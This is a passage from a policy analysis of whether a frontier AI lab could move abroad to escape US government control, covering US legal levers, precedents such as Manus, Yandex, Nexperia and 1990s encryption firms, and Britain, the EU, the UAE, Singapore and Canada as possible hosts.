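Allied governments would object to sanctions on a lab they had welcomed. Woodruff thinks Washington could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the lab's leaders and cutting the lab off from particular American services, without punishing the host country. He also points out that the United States has overridden allies before. When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union forbade its companies to comply, but large ones such as the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to the American market.

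A frontier lab would be worth much more to Europe than trade with Iran was, so European governments might resist harder. They also have more leverage. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and American chip designers depend on factories that use them. A president might decide that keeping one lab was not worth a trade war that could disrupt chip supplies, especially if the lab offered to keep serving the American government from London. Allies usually gave way in Woodruff's precedents, but they were never defending an asset this valuable.

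His treatment of model weights needs a larger correction. He wrote that moving a lab's intellectual property out of the country would be illegal, which was too strong at the time because the Commerce Department wasn't enforcing its only specific control on weights. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote more carefully that the government could block such a transfer, and the June directive proved him right. But a lab that moved its weights before receiving such a directive might not break any rule.

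The argument is weakest if the president doesn't want to stop the lab, because the president doesn't have to use any of the powers Woodruff describes. A president who opposed a restrictive AI law, but couldn't persuade Congress to repeal it, might be glad to see a friendly company escape it. Another might approve a move to Britain as part of a joint defence project. Woodruff's evidence of bipartisan concern makes either case unlikely, and a lab on such good terms with the White House would usually have less reason to leave.

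Permission from one president would also not bind the next. A foreign site takes about two years to build, so a lab that got approval early in a president's term could finish its first site before the term ended. But it would still need American-designed chips, and the next president could refuse to license them.

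## What happened to technology companies that tried to leave?

No frontier lab has tried to leave its home country. The closest case is Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved to Singapore in 2025, sold itself to Meta and then had to undo the sale on Beijing's orders. A Russian internet group, a Dutch chipmaker and the American encryption companies of the 1990s met different kinds of resistance, and some kept more of what they had tried to move than Manus did.

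### From Beijing to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task, such as researching a market and writing a report on it, with little supervision. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, built the software that plans the steps, operates other programs and tracks progress, but didn't train the large models underneath. Ji Yichao, the company's chief scientist, said in March 2025 that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and on adapted versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open models. The company therefore had only code, some engineers and a corporate structure to move, with no frontier weights or giant data centre.

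Xiao Hong, Ji and Zhang Tao founded the business in Beijing in 2022 and later had an office in Wuhan. Its early backers included the Chinese internet company Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund. In April 2025, a month after the agent's launch, the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at $500 million, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The US Treasury had begun restricting American investment in Chinese AI three months earlier, and it soon began asking about Benchmark's stake.

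In July 2025 Manus announced that it had moved to Singapore. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that the company may have wanted to escape this American scrutiny and gain easier access to Nvidia's chips. Chinese press reports at the time said that only about 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China would go to Singapore, and the company laid off most of the rest.

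Meta completed its purchase of Manus on 29 December for more than $2 billion, four times the April valuation. It promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). By March 2026 about 100 Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, Fintech News Singapore reports, and the founders had joined Meta's AI division.

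### How Beijing reversed the sale

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it and other departments would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. The Financial Times reported that officials summoned Xiao and Ji to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. When a reporter asked about the ban the day after that story appeared, the foreign ministry said it had no information, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

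On 27 April, 119 days after the sale closed, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, published a one-sentence decision prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and ordering the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law".

It wasn't obvious that China could enforce the order, because the buyer was American, the company was Singaporean and the money had already changed hands. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* conceded that it might have no effect. But China had power over most of the people and companies involved. Two of the founders were in Beijing and couldn't leave. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, which had sold their shares to Meta, all do most of their business in China.

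Meta was also exposed, because Chinese companies buy a great deal of advertising on Facebook and Instagram to reach customers abroad. Meta reported about $18 billion in revenue from China in 2024, which was 11 per cent of its total and about nine times the price of Manus. Fintech News Singapore describes Meta's commercial presence in China as minimal, which is true of its apps, because China blocks them, but not of its advertising sales. Nobody outside the negotiations knows which of these pressures mattered most.

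In early June, Meta began the separation by cutting Manus staff off from its data systems and telling its own employees to stop using Manus's product, as Stan reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). At the time, the founders were trying to raise $1 billion towards a buyback. Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were joining a purchase at $2 billion, roughly what Meta had paid.

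In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since Meta took over, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. The company began operating independently again under its founders on 1 September, four months after the order.

The founders' position is less clear. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in mid-August Beijing was planning to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. The NDRC and other regulators still had to approve the final separation plan. 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* reports that the regulators had told the company its operations would be unaffected once it left Meta.

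### Where Manus is now

Manus has done well commercially. On 8 October its parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also investing (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026)). The deal reportedly valued the company at about $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. Annualised revenue grew from about $100 million in December 2025 to between $400 million and $500 million by the end of June, while its managers were also dealing with two governments' rules and a forced separation.

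However, Manus's ownership and hiring have moved back towards China. Tencent took over Benchmark's shares during the buyback and became the largest outside institutional investor, according to 凤凰网's *Manus完成超5亿美元融资，北京放出17个新岗位* (2026). All five investors named in the October announcement are Chinese or invest mainly in China. On the same day, Manus advertised 17 new jobs, all in Beijing. It is also building a product for the Chinese market that it had abandoned a year earlier.

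The company has also considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a stock market listing in Hong Kong, though AsiaOne's source says that process won't start before 2027. On 30 November Xiao registered another Beijing company, which he owns entirely (东方财富网's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026)). Its registered capital is 1,000 yuan, about $140, so it may be just a shell for a later reorganisation.

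Manus may keep its Singapore base, and the founders still run the business. What they lost was the freedom to choose an American owner.

### The legal grounds

China's technology export rules looked like the natural basis for the case. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In August 2020, when President Trump was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added some AI technologies, including software that recommends content by analysing users' behaviour. Zhan Kai, a lawyer at Yuanda Partners cited in Caixin's digest of its report, thought that Manus's software for planning tasks and calling on other tools might fall within the catalogue. If so, moving the code to Singapore could have required a licence, even though Manus had no large model of its own.

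Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* notes that many lawyers had expected China to use export controls, but the order came from the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. The review rules, which took effect in January 2021, cover foreign investments in military industries and investments that give a foreigner control of a company in other sensitive fields, such as important information technology.

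Investment review probably suited Beijing better than export controls because it lets officials order an investor to sell what it has bought and restore the earlier situation. A penalty for exporting code without a licence would have punished Manus for the move but left Meta as the owner. The Foreign Investment Law also makes review decisions final, so Meta had no obvious way to appeal.

The weak point in China's case is jurisdiction, because the rules apply to foreign investment inside China and Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* lists this as an open question. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* offers the fullest argument for China's position. Manus first moved its key staff and technology out of its Chinese companies, leaving them with only minor business. The paper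 argues that these steps together transferred the core of a Chinese company abroad, though each might look harmless, and that the foreign purchase was the last part of a single transaction that began in Beijing.

Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) says the reviewers looked at where the technology came from, how the intellectual property had left China and where the engineering team had developed. O'Melveny notes that the order mentions the Manus "project" and no legal entity. These readings are plausible, but the published decision gives no reasons, so lawyers are partly inferring what the reasons were.

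Chinese officials could apparently treat a company's earlier move abroad as part of a later sale, whereas American investment review may not apply when existing shareholders move a company abroad. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of China's review to unwind a cross-border AI deal, so a company planning a similar move in 2025 would have found no precedent.

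### China's wider limits on people and money

Beijing has since made its position more explicit in new outbound-investment rules, State Council Decree No. 837, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Mandal (2026) explains in *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again* that the rules let regulators, under specified conditions, require the reversal of overseas deals that have already closed. The rules also cover Chinese-origin technology, talent and intellectual property at companies incorporated elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*.

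Regulators are also restricting where Chinese AI companies raise money. They have reportedly told Moonshot AI and StepFun, which train large models, to refuse American funding unless the government approves it, and ByteDance faces similar scrutiny. The securities regulator has become stricter about the offshore holding companies that many Chinese firms use to list in Hong Kong, as Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes.

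China began restricting travel by AI staff before the Manus case. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Chinese law also lets the authorities stop a citizen at the border if they believe that the person's departure may harm national security, without first charging them with a crime.

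Further Chinese exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026 for citizens who have done something abroad that officials consider both illegal and harmful to national security. Officials can bar them from leaving again for six months to three years after they return, and no court is involved, according to HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation. The rules aren't specific to AI, but a founder who had moved technology abroad without a licence would have to consider them before visiting family in China.

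*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Chinese founders have responded by cancelling plans to move abroad or raise Western money. Gordon expects another response, with founders setting up abroad from the beginning. China would then have less to reclaim, because the technology would never have been developed there.

The Chinese government raised no public objection when Manus moved to Singapore in July 2025, and acted only after an American company bought it. The case therefore doesn't prove that China stops every AI company from leaving. If Manus had stayed independent, it might have been able to remain in Singapore without trouble. The July rules make it less certain that the next company could do the same, particularly if it trains frontier models.

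### Yandex and the price of leaving Russia

Yandex, which ran Russia's main search engine and largest taxi service, already had a Dutch parent company when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The parent was listed on Nasdaq, and investors had valued it at about $30 billion in late 2021. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares within days of the invasion. The European Union later sanctioned Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, who stepped down as chief executive.

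Being legally Dutch gave Yandex's parent company little protection. A Finnish electricity supplier ended its contract with a Yandex data centre near Helsinki, and the data centre had to run on diesel generators for a time. In Russia, a foundation set up in 2019 could already block transfers of Yandex's important technology. The Russian government also had to approve any sale by owners from countries it considered unfriendly, and it required a discount of at least half the market value.

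In February 2024 the parent agreed to sell the Russian business to a group of Russian managers and investors for 475 billion roubles, paid in cash and the parent's own shares. The sale closed that July, when the price was worth about $5.4 billion. The Russian business had generated more than 95 per cent of the group's revenue. The parent kept the Finnish data centre, about 1,300 employees and four young businesses in cloud computing, AI training data, self-driving vehicles and education.

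Yandex's Dutch parent company renamed itself Nebius, returned to trading on Nasdaq in October 2024 and concentrated on renting out computing power for AI. That December, investors including Nvidia put in $700 million. In September 2025, Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion of computing capacity through 2031, mostly from a new site in New Jersey. The contract is worth more than three times what the company received for nearly all of its Russian business.

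Russia wanted the search engine, the customers and the data, all of which stayed, so it didn't need to keep the parent company. The owners left with a small part of the group and took a large loss, but that part was in a line of business that soon became very valuable.

### Nexperia and the Dutch freeze

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government came to believe that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of its owner, Wingtech, was moving technology and production from Europe to China. Reuters later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that he had planned to cut about 40 per cent of the European workforce and had already sent chip designs from a British factory.

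On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, became the first minister to use the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for protecting essential supplies. His order barred Nexperia for up to a year from moving assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without his approval. The government didn't take ownership, and the factories kept running. Nexperia's European managers had also gone to a court in Amsterdam, which suspended Zhang on 1 October and soon put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. The managers complained, among other things, that Zhang had made Nexperia order far more silicon than it needed from another company he owned.

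China retaliated on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. About 70 per cent of the chips that Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, the last stage of production, so carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda stopped work at a plant in Mexico. China began granting exemptions in November, after talks between Trump and Xi. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it.

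The court kept its measures in place and in February 2026 ordered a full investigation of the company. The Dutch had kept the designs and machines that were still in Europe, but by then the company's European and Chinese sides were operating largely as separate businesses. The European side had stopped sending silicon to the Chinese packaging plant, which was looking for suppliers in China.

### Writing encryption abroad

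In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of software with strong encryption. American companies could usually export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long, which allow about a trillion combinations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Foreign customers had good reason to want 128-bit keys, and foreign competitors could supply them.

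The controls covered American software but didn't stop a programmer in Moscow or Brisbane from writing equivalent software independently. In May 1997 Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell strong encryption software written by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it held a 10 per cent stake. The rules also barred US citizens from giving foreigners technical help with such products, so the Commerce Department investigated whether Sun had helped Elvis+, and Sun put the sale on hold.

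RSA Data Security, a Californian encryption company, kept the work more separate. In January 1999 it opened a subsidiary in Brisbane, built around two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had written a free encryption library without American help. The subsidiary could sell 128-bit products almost anywhere.

The makers of the email encryption program PGP used a third method, publishing its source code in printed books, which the export rules exempted. Volunteers in Europe scanned and corrected thousands of pages, and in 1997 they released a version that anyone could use. The next year Network Associates, which had bought PGP, arranged for a Swiss company to build a commercial version in the same way.

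The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, allowing companies to export most retail encryption products of any strength after one review. Foreign products had weakened the case for the controls, but software companies' lobbying and the court cases about code as speech also contributed to the change. The new rules removed companies' main reason for developing encryption offshore.

### How the cases compare

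| Case | What moved | Did the home state object? | Main lever | When it acted | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025–26 | Code, engineers and ownership | Yes, once an American company bought it | Exit ban and investment review | Four months after the sale | A growing business with mainly Chinese investors |
| Yandex, 2022–24 | The parent's foreign assets and 1,300 staff | Not to the parent leaving without the Russian business | Approval of the sale at a forced discount | Before the sale | Less than 5 per cent of revenue, which became Nebius |
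| Nexperia, 2025–26 | Designs and production, by the Dutch account | Yes | Emergency supply law, alongside a court case | While assets were moving | A company split in two |
| Encryption, 1997–2000 | The writing of new code | Yes, if Americans helped | Export controls | Before and during development | Strong products made abroad |

Companies that tried to leave kept more of their business when their home government had less leverage over them. RSA's Australian programmers had never needed anything from the United States, so the US government had nothing to withhold from them. Yandex could keep its Finnish data centre because it was already outside Russia. Manus's founders and investors still had ties to China, which gave the Chinese government enough leverage over the company even though it seemed to have moved everything.

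### What carries over to a frontier lab

The encryption companies' method would appeal to a lab because it avoids moving any controlled technology. Researchers in London could train a new model from scratch without American weights or code, much as Young and Hudson wrote their library in Australia. The lab's American staff would also be freer to help than Sun's were. But a London lab would need huge numbers of chips that the United States could withhold, while Young and Hudson needed only ordinary computers.

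A frontier lab couldn't move as easily as Manus, which rents other companies' models and could move 40 engineers and be back in business within weeks. Manus also shows that a government can use a company's people and investors to put pressure on it, even if the company owns almost no hardware. The United States has much less power than China to keep founders in the country, but American banks, shareholders and suppliers could put similar pressure on a lab.

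Yandex's case is a more realistic guide to what a lab might take with it. If Anthropic left with 5 per cent of its computing capacity, it would have a quarter of a gigawatt, which would cost about $11.5 billion to build at recent prices. That could support a serious company, though not one at the frontier. Nebius also recovered with help from Nvidia, which invested in it, and Microsoft, which became its largest customer. A lab that left the United States against the government's wishes couldn't count on that kind of American help, so its recovery would probably be slower.

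The Dutch action against Nexperia suggests that a state can quickly freeze a company's assets without taking it over. It also shows that another country can make the freeze damaging if it controls a necessary stage of production. A lab with researchers in one country and data centres in another could be divided in much the same way. But a lab can copy its model weights far more quickly than a factory can duplicate a chip-making machine. If both halves of the lab had a copy, they could run the same model on the day they separated. The half with more computing power would then be better placed to train the next one.

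China could reverse the Manus sale after four months because little had been permanently lost, and the founders answered a summons to Beijing. American officials would have less need to reverse a lab's move, because they could intervene while its foreign site was still under construction. But the lab could challenge them in court, which Meta apparently could not do in China.

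## Which countries could host a frontier lab?

A lab that left the United States would need a country with enough electricity, money and researchers, and a government willing to defend it when Washington objected. A lab that feared seizure at home would also have to consider whether the new government was any less likely to seize it.

The table compares five possible hosts. The European column mostly describes France, which has the most electricity to spare. The table leaves out China because a lab headquartered there would need an American licence to get advanced chips anywhere in the world.

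| | Britain | European Union | United Arab Emirates | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and power by 2028 | Weak: long waits for the grid | Moderate: spare power in France, few large sites | Strong on paper: 5 gigawatts planned | Weak: little land or power | Moderate: good resources, few large sites |
| Capital | Moderate | Large in total, but scattered | Very strong | Strong for its size | Moderate: big pension funds |
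| Talent | Strong | Strong | Weak: mostly imported | Moderate | Strong |
| Law on training and release | Few AI rules, strict copyright | Strictest of the five | Few rules, little tested | Most favourable on copyright | Few AI rules, unsettled copyright |
| Exposure to US pressure | High | Medium | Very high | High | Very high |
| Host's power over the lab | High, but courts can check it | High, split between Brussels and capitals | Highest, with few checks | High | High, but courts can check it |

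### Britain

London is the most natural place for a lab's researchers to go. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and Constantin reports that AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of office space in the city in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. Staff who moved there with their employer could find other AI jobs if the venture failed.

After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, British officials tried to persuade the company to expand in the UK. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* describes proposals from the science and technology department, ranging from a bigger London office to a dual listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade in London as well as New York. The prime minister's office supported the proposals, and officials planned to present them to Dario Amodei when he visited in late May. London's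 mayor, Sadiq Khan, also wrote to invite the company to the city.

The officials were proposing only a partial relocation. Anthropic did take a much larger London office, but in November it listed on Nasdaq.

After the June export directive, Downing Street asked the White House to exempt British users, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had indicated they would sooner relax the restrictions for everyone than for one ally. If a lab's staff and data centres were in Britain, the government would have more to bargain with, but it would also be asking for much more than it did in June.

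Electricity is the biggest practical obstacle. Nscale, the London company that rents Anthropic capacity in West Virginia, planned to open what it called Britain's largest AI supercomputer at Loughton in Essex in 2027. The local grid can't supply it, and *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reports a delay of several years. *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the site needs 90 megawatts and is unlikely to open before 2030. Ninety megawatts is less than a tenth of the one gigawatt that would replace a fifth of Anthropic's computing power.

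Loughton isn't an isolated case. In July the energy regulator, Ofgem, counted about 315 data-centre projects waiting for 73 gigawatts of grid capacity, while only about 2 gigawatts of data centres were connected (Anthony, GridteamAI, *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, 2026). Forty of the projects are for at least 500 megawatts each. Many of the 315 are probably speculative, but a newly arrived lab would still have to join the queue or buy a place in it.

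Even a place near the front of the grid queue isn't secure. Of 340 projects of all kinds with a protected connection date, 210 will have the date or the connection point changed, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026). Microsoft left a UK AI data center project because of electricity delays, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026).

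The British government wants data centres built faster. Koopman (2026), in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, reports a Budget promise to speed up their grid connections, though projects are also stuck in the planning system. In November the growth minister said data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). InternetUA reports that about 100 British data centres plan to build their own gas-fired power stations. This would avoid the wait for the grid, but manufacturers of large gas turbines have orders until around the end of the decade.

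British electricity is also expensive. In 2023 industrial users paid about 26 pence per kilowatt-hour, roughly four times the American price. A data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment would use about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, including cooling. At those prices the annual bill would be about £2.7 billion, or £2 billion more than in the United States. A lab that could afford $46 billion for the site could probably pay this, but would be at a disadvantage against American rivals every year. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its British data-centre project, and blamed energy costs and regulation.

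Public money wouldn't make much difference to a frontier lab in Britain. According to The Next Web, the government has a £500 million fund for British AI developers, which would pay for about 15 megawatts of computing capacity. A lab in London would still have to raise most of its money from private investors, many of them American.

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but its copyright law is a problem for a lab that wants to train models there. The law allows copying for data mining without the owner's permission only if the research is non-commercial. In November 2025 the High Court mostly rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against the British company Stability AI, ruling that the weights of its image model were not an infringing copy of the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself because it couldn't show that the training had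 happened in Britain, a defence that would not be available to a lab that had moved its training there.

The British government would have considerable power over a lab once it arrived. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must get approval before taking more than 25 per cent of a company that does certain work in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can also examine other deals, including purchases of intellectual property, up to five years after they close. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Later that year they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of a chip factory in Wales.

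The Act could apply as soon as a lab reorganised itself under a British parent, because the parent would be acquiring the lab's existing London subsidiary. A government that wanted the lab would presumably approve. The lab would have more trouble later if it tried to sell a stake to a Gulf fund or license its weights to a company in a third country.

A lab that left America to avoid nationalisation might be easier to seize in Britain. A British prime minister with a majority can usually pass whatever law is needed, whereas Congress is often divided. In April 2025, for example, Parliament met on a Saturday and in one day passed a law that let ministers direct British Steel, which was Chinese-owned. Human rights law would normally entitle the owners to compensation, but it gives governments a lot of freedom over the amount.

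### The European Union

Austria made the most explicit public offer. In late June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to suggest exploring "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values. He didn't explain how the move would work, and he accepted that people would doubt it was possible.

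Pröll's list omits electricity and chips, which a lab would need most. Market access is an odd offer, because Anthropic was already selling its models throughout the EU when an American order interrupted the sales.

Virkkunen's office had not publicly replied to Austria's letter when Stanciuc (2026) covered it in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, and Washington lifted the remaining controls the next day. In *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, The Decoder thought the Commission was unlikely to pursue the proposal. It also thought Anthropic was unlikely to accept, partly because Trump might retaliate and partly because the company is more patriotic than Europeans tend to assume.

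Anthropic's behaviour two weeks later supports that judgement. At a European Parliament hearing on 14 July, its representative said the company would keep working with the US government on a stable framework for access to its models, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. The committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent a member of its technical staff. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

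Europe's support for its own companies complicates any invitation to a foreign lab. In June the European Commission proposed favouring European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Under such a rule, an American lab with a European office might lose business, while a lab that had moved completely might qualify as European and benefit. But it would then compete for those contracts with Mistral, which the French government has strongly supported.

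The EU's plans for public computing power are too small for a frontier lab. Its gigafactory programme, announced in 2025, planned for up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. With recent Nvidia chips, all five together would need about one gigawatt of power. The sites would be in different places, none would open before 2028, and European companies and scientists would also expect to use them.

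France is a better prospect because it has spare electricity. In 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, an average of about 10 gigawatts, or twice what Anthropic expects to be using at the end of 2026. Most French electricity comes from nuclear plants, so a lab's power costs would depend less on gas prices there than in Britain.

But the largest French data centres have not been built yet. Leicht considered a one-gigawatt site planned by the cloud company Fluidstack the most ambitious in Europe, but in March the project had only reached a memorandum of understanding. A group that includes Mistral and MGX, Abu Dhabi's state AI investor, plans a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, near Paris, and aims to open the first part in 2028. A lab that took over the whole campus would have less than a tenth of the 15 gigawatts that Anthropic plans for 2028.

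The AI Act already applies to any lab that offers its models in the EU, so moving there would add less of a burden than it might seem. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to follow the EU's code of practice for such models.

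The move would make the Act easier for officials to enforce. The AI Office can demand documents and request access to models, but it has struggled to get them, including for Anthropic's Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). A lab with its managers in Paris and its weights in Fouju would find it much harder to put off such requests. The AI Office can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which would do more damage if that market were also the lab's home.

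European copyright law is more generous than Britain's but less predictable than a lab would like. It lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has opted out, and the AI Act requires developers to respect those opt-outs. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. By that reasoning, a model's weights can contain illegal copies. The London court had decided nearly the opposite a week earlier. In June 2025 a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, though the company later paid $1.5 billion to settle a claim about pirated copies.

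Privacy law adds another uncertainty. Text from the web contains a lot of personal information, and a developer needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation to train on it. Regulators accept that a company's legitimate interests can provide that basis, but they judge each case separately and can impose fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Leicht argues that a host would have to let labs train at least as freely as they can in the United States, or the most important work would stay in the United States. Ireland or France couldn't promise that alone, because the EU sets the main rules.

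National governments in the EU keep their own powers over companies, as the Dutch freeze on Nexperia showed. France can review foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and in 2020 it stopped the American firm Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision components. A lab in the EU would therefore have to satisfy both its national government and the EU, though each might restrain the other.

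### The United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi has the largest plan, a 5-gigawatt AI campus that the US and Emirati governments announced during Trump's visit in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is building it. The first large project on the campus, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and its partners, who planned to open the first 200 megawatts during 2026.

Much less than 5 gigawatts is running. No site in the UAE in Epoch AI's late-November overview was larger than the 473-megawatt site in Malaysia. The UAE can probably generate the power it needs. Its nuclear plant at Barakah has a capacity of 5.6 gigawatts, and the state energy company Masdar is building a solar farm, due in 2027, with enough batteries to supply one gigawatt day and night.

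Money would be the smallest obstacle to moving a lab to Abu Dhabi. The emirate's state funds manage more than $1.5 trillion by most estimates, and the $230 billion needed to replace Anthropic's computing capacity is about 15 per cent of that. Emirati investors already know the industry, since MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

The United States has kept leverage over the campus. Under the 2025 agreement, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in their own country, and American companies were to run much of the campus's capacity. The US government also has to license the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Those chips need about 70 megawatts, so filling a 5-gigawatt campus would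 take about 70 approvals of that size.

These conditions make Abu Dhabi a good place for an American lab to expand with the US government's approval, but a lab in conflict with that government would be poorly placed there because it could be refused its next licence.

The ruling family would have unusually direct power over the lab. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, is the national security adviser and chairs both G42 and MGX. He could therefore chair both the lab's landlord and its largest investor while being responsible for state security. The Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, has its own commercial courts that apply English common law. These would help the lab in a dispute with a supplier, but much less in a dispute with Sheikh Tahnoon.

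Anthropic's reasons for leaving America would count against Abu Dhabi. Its quarrel with the Pentagon was partly about domestic surveillance, and the Emirates have fewer legal limits on surveillance than the United States. Any lab would also have to bring most of its researchers. The Emirates have opened a specialist AI university and charge no personal income tax, but they have no pool of people who have trained frontier models.

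The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed that data centres in the Gulf could be attacked, a danger most investors had treated as remote. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE by name.

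A lab can protect its weights from such an attack by keeping copies elsewhere, but it can't do the same for a $46 billion building. Training is especially vulnerable because it needs its chips in one place. Customers' requests can go to another site, as Amazon's customers found, but only if the lab has spare capacity there. A lab with all its computing power in Abu Dhabi would have no spare capacity elsewhere.

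The war also deepened the UAE's dependence on the United States, which supplies much of its missile defence and keeps forces at Al Dhafra air base, near the capital. If the Emirati government had to choose between a lab and American protection of its cities, it would very probably choose the protection.

### Singapore and Canada

Singapore has the most favourable copyright law of the five. Since 2021 it has allowed companies to copy works for computational analysis, including commercial analysis, as long as they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners can't remove that right by contract. It also has capital, since its sovereign fund GIC co-led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI is already spending S$300 million on a laboratory there with about 200 jobs, and Anthropic opened an office in October and signed a memorandum with the government on AI safety,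 as Constantin reports. But Singapore's data centres used only about 1.4 gigawatts in total in 2024, and the government rations new capacity because land and power are scarce. A lab could put its machines across the border in Malaysia, but it would need American licences for the chips once it was no longer an American company. Singapore could also come under pressure from both the United States and China, as the Manus case showed.

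Canada has a strong research community in Toronto and Montreal, large pension funds, and plentiful natural gas and hydroelectric power, though Quebec now rations electricity for big new users. Moving there would disrupt employees' lives less than moving to any other host country. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, has also taken the risk of dependence seriously, comparing the shutdown of Anthropic's models to the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web. But Canada would probably find it harder to protect a frontier lab from American pressure than to host one, because it sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. On 27 June 2025 Trump ended trade talks because of a Canadian tax on digital services, and two days later Canada dropped the tax. Ottawa can review foreign investments on security grounds, and in 2024 it ordered TikTok to close its Canadian business,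 though it later agreed to reconsider.

### Is there anywhere to go?

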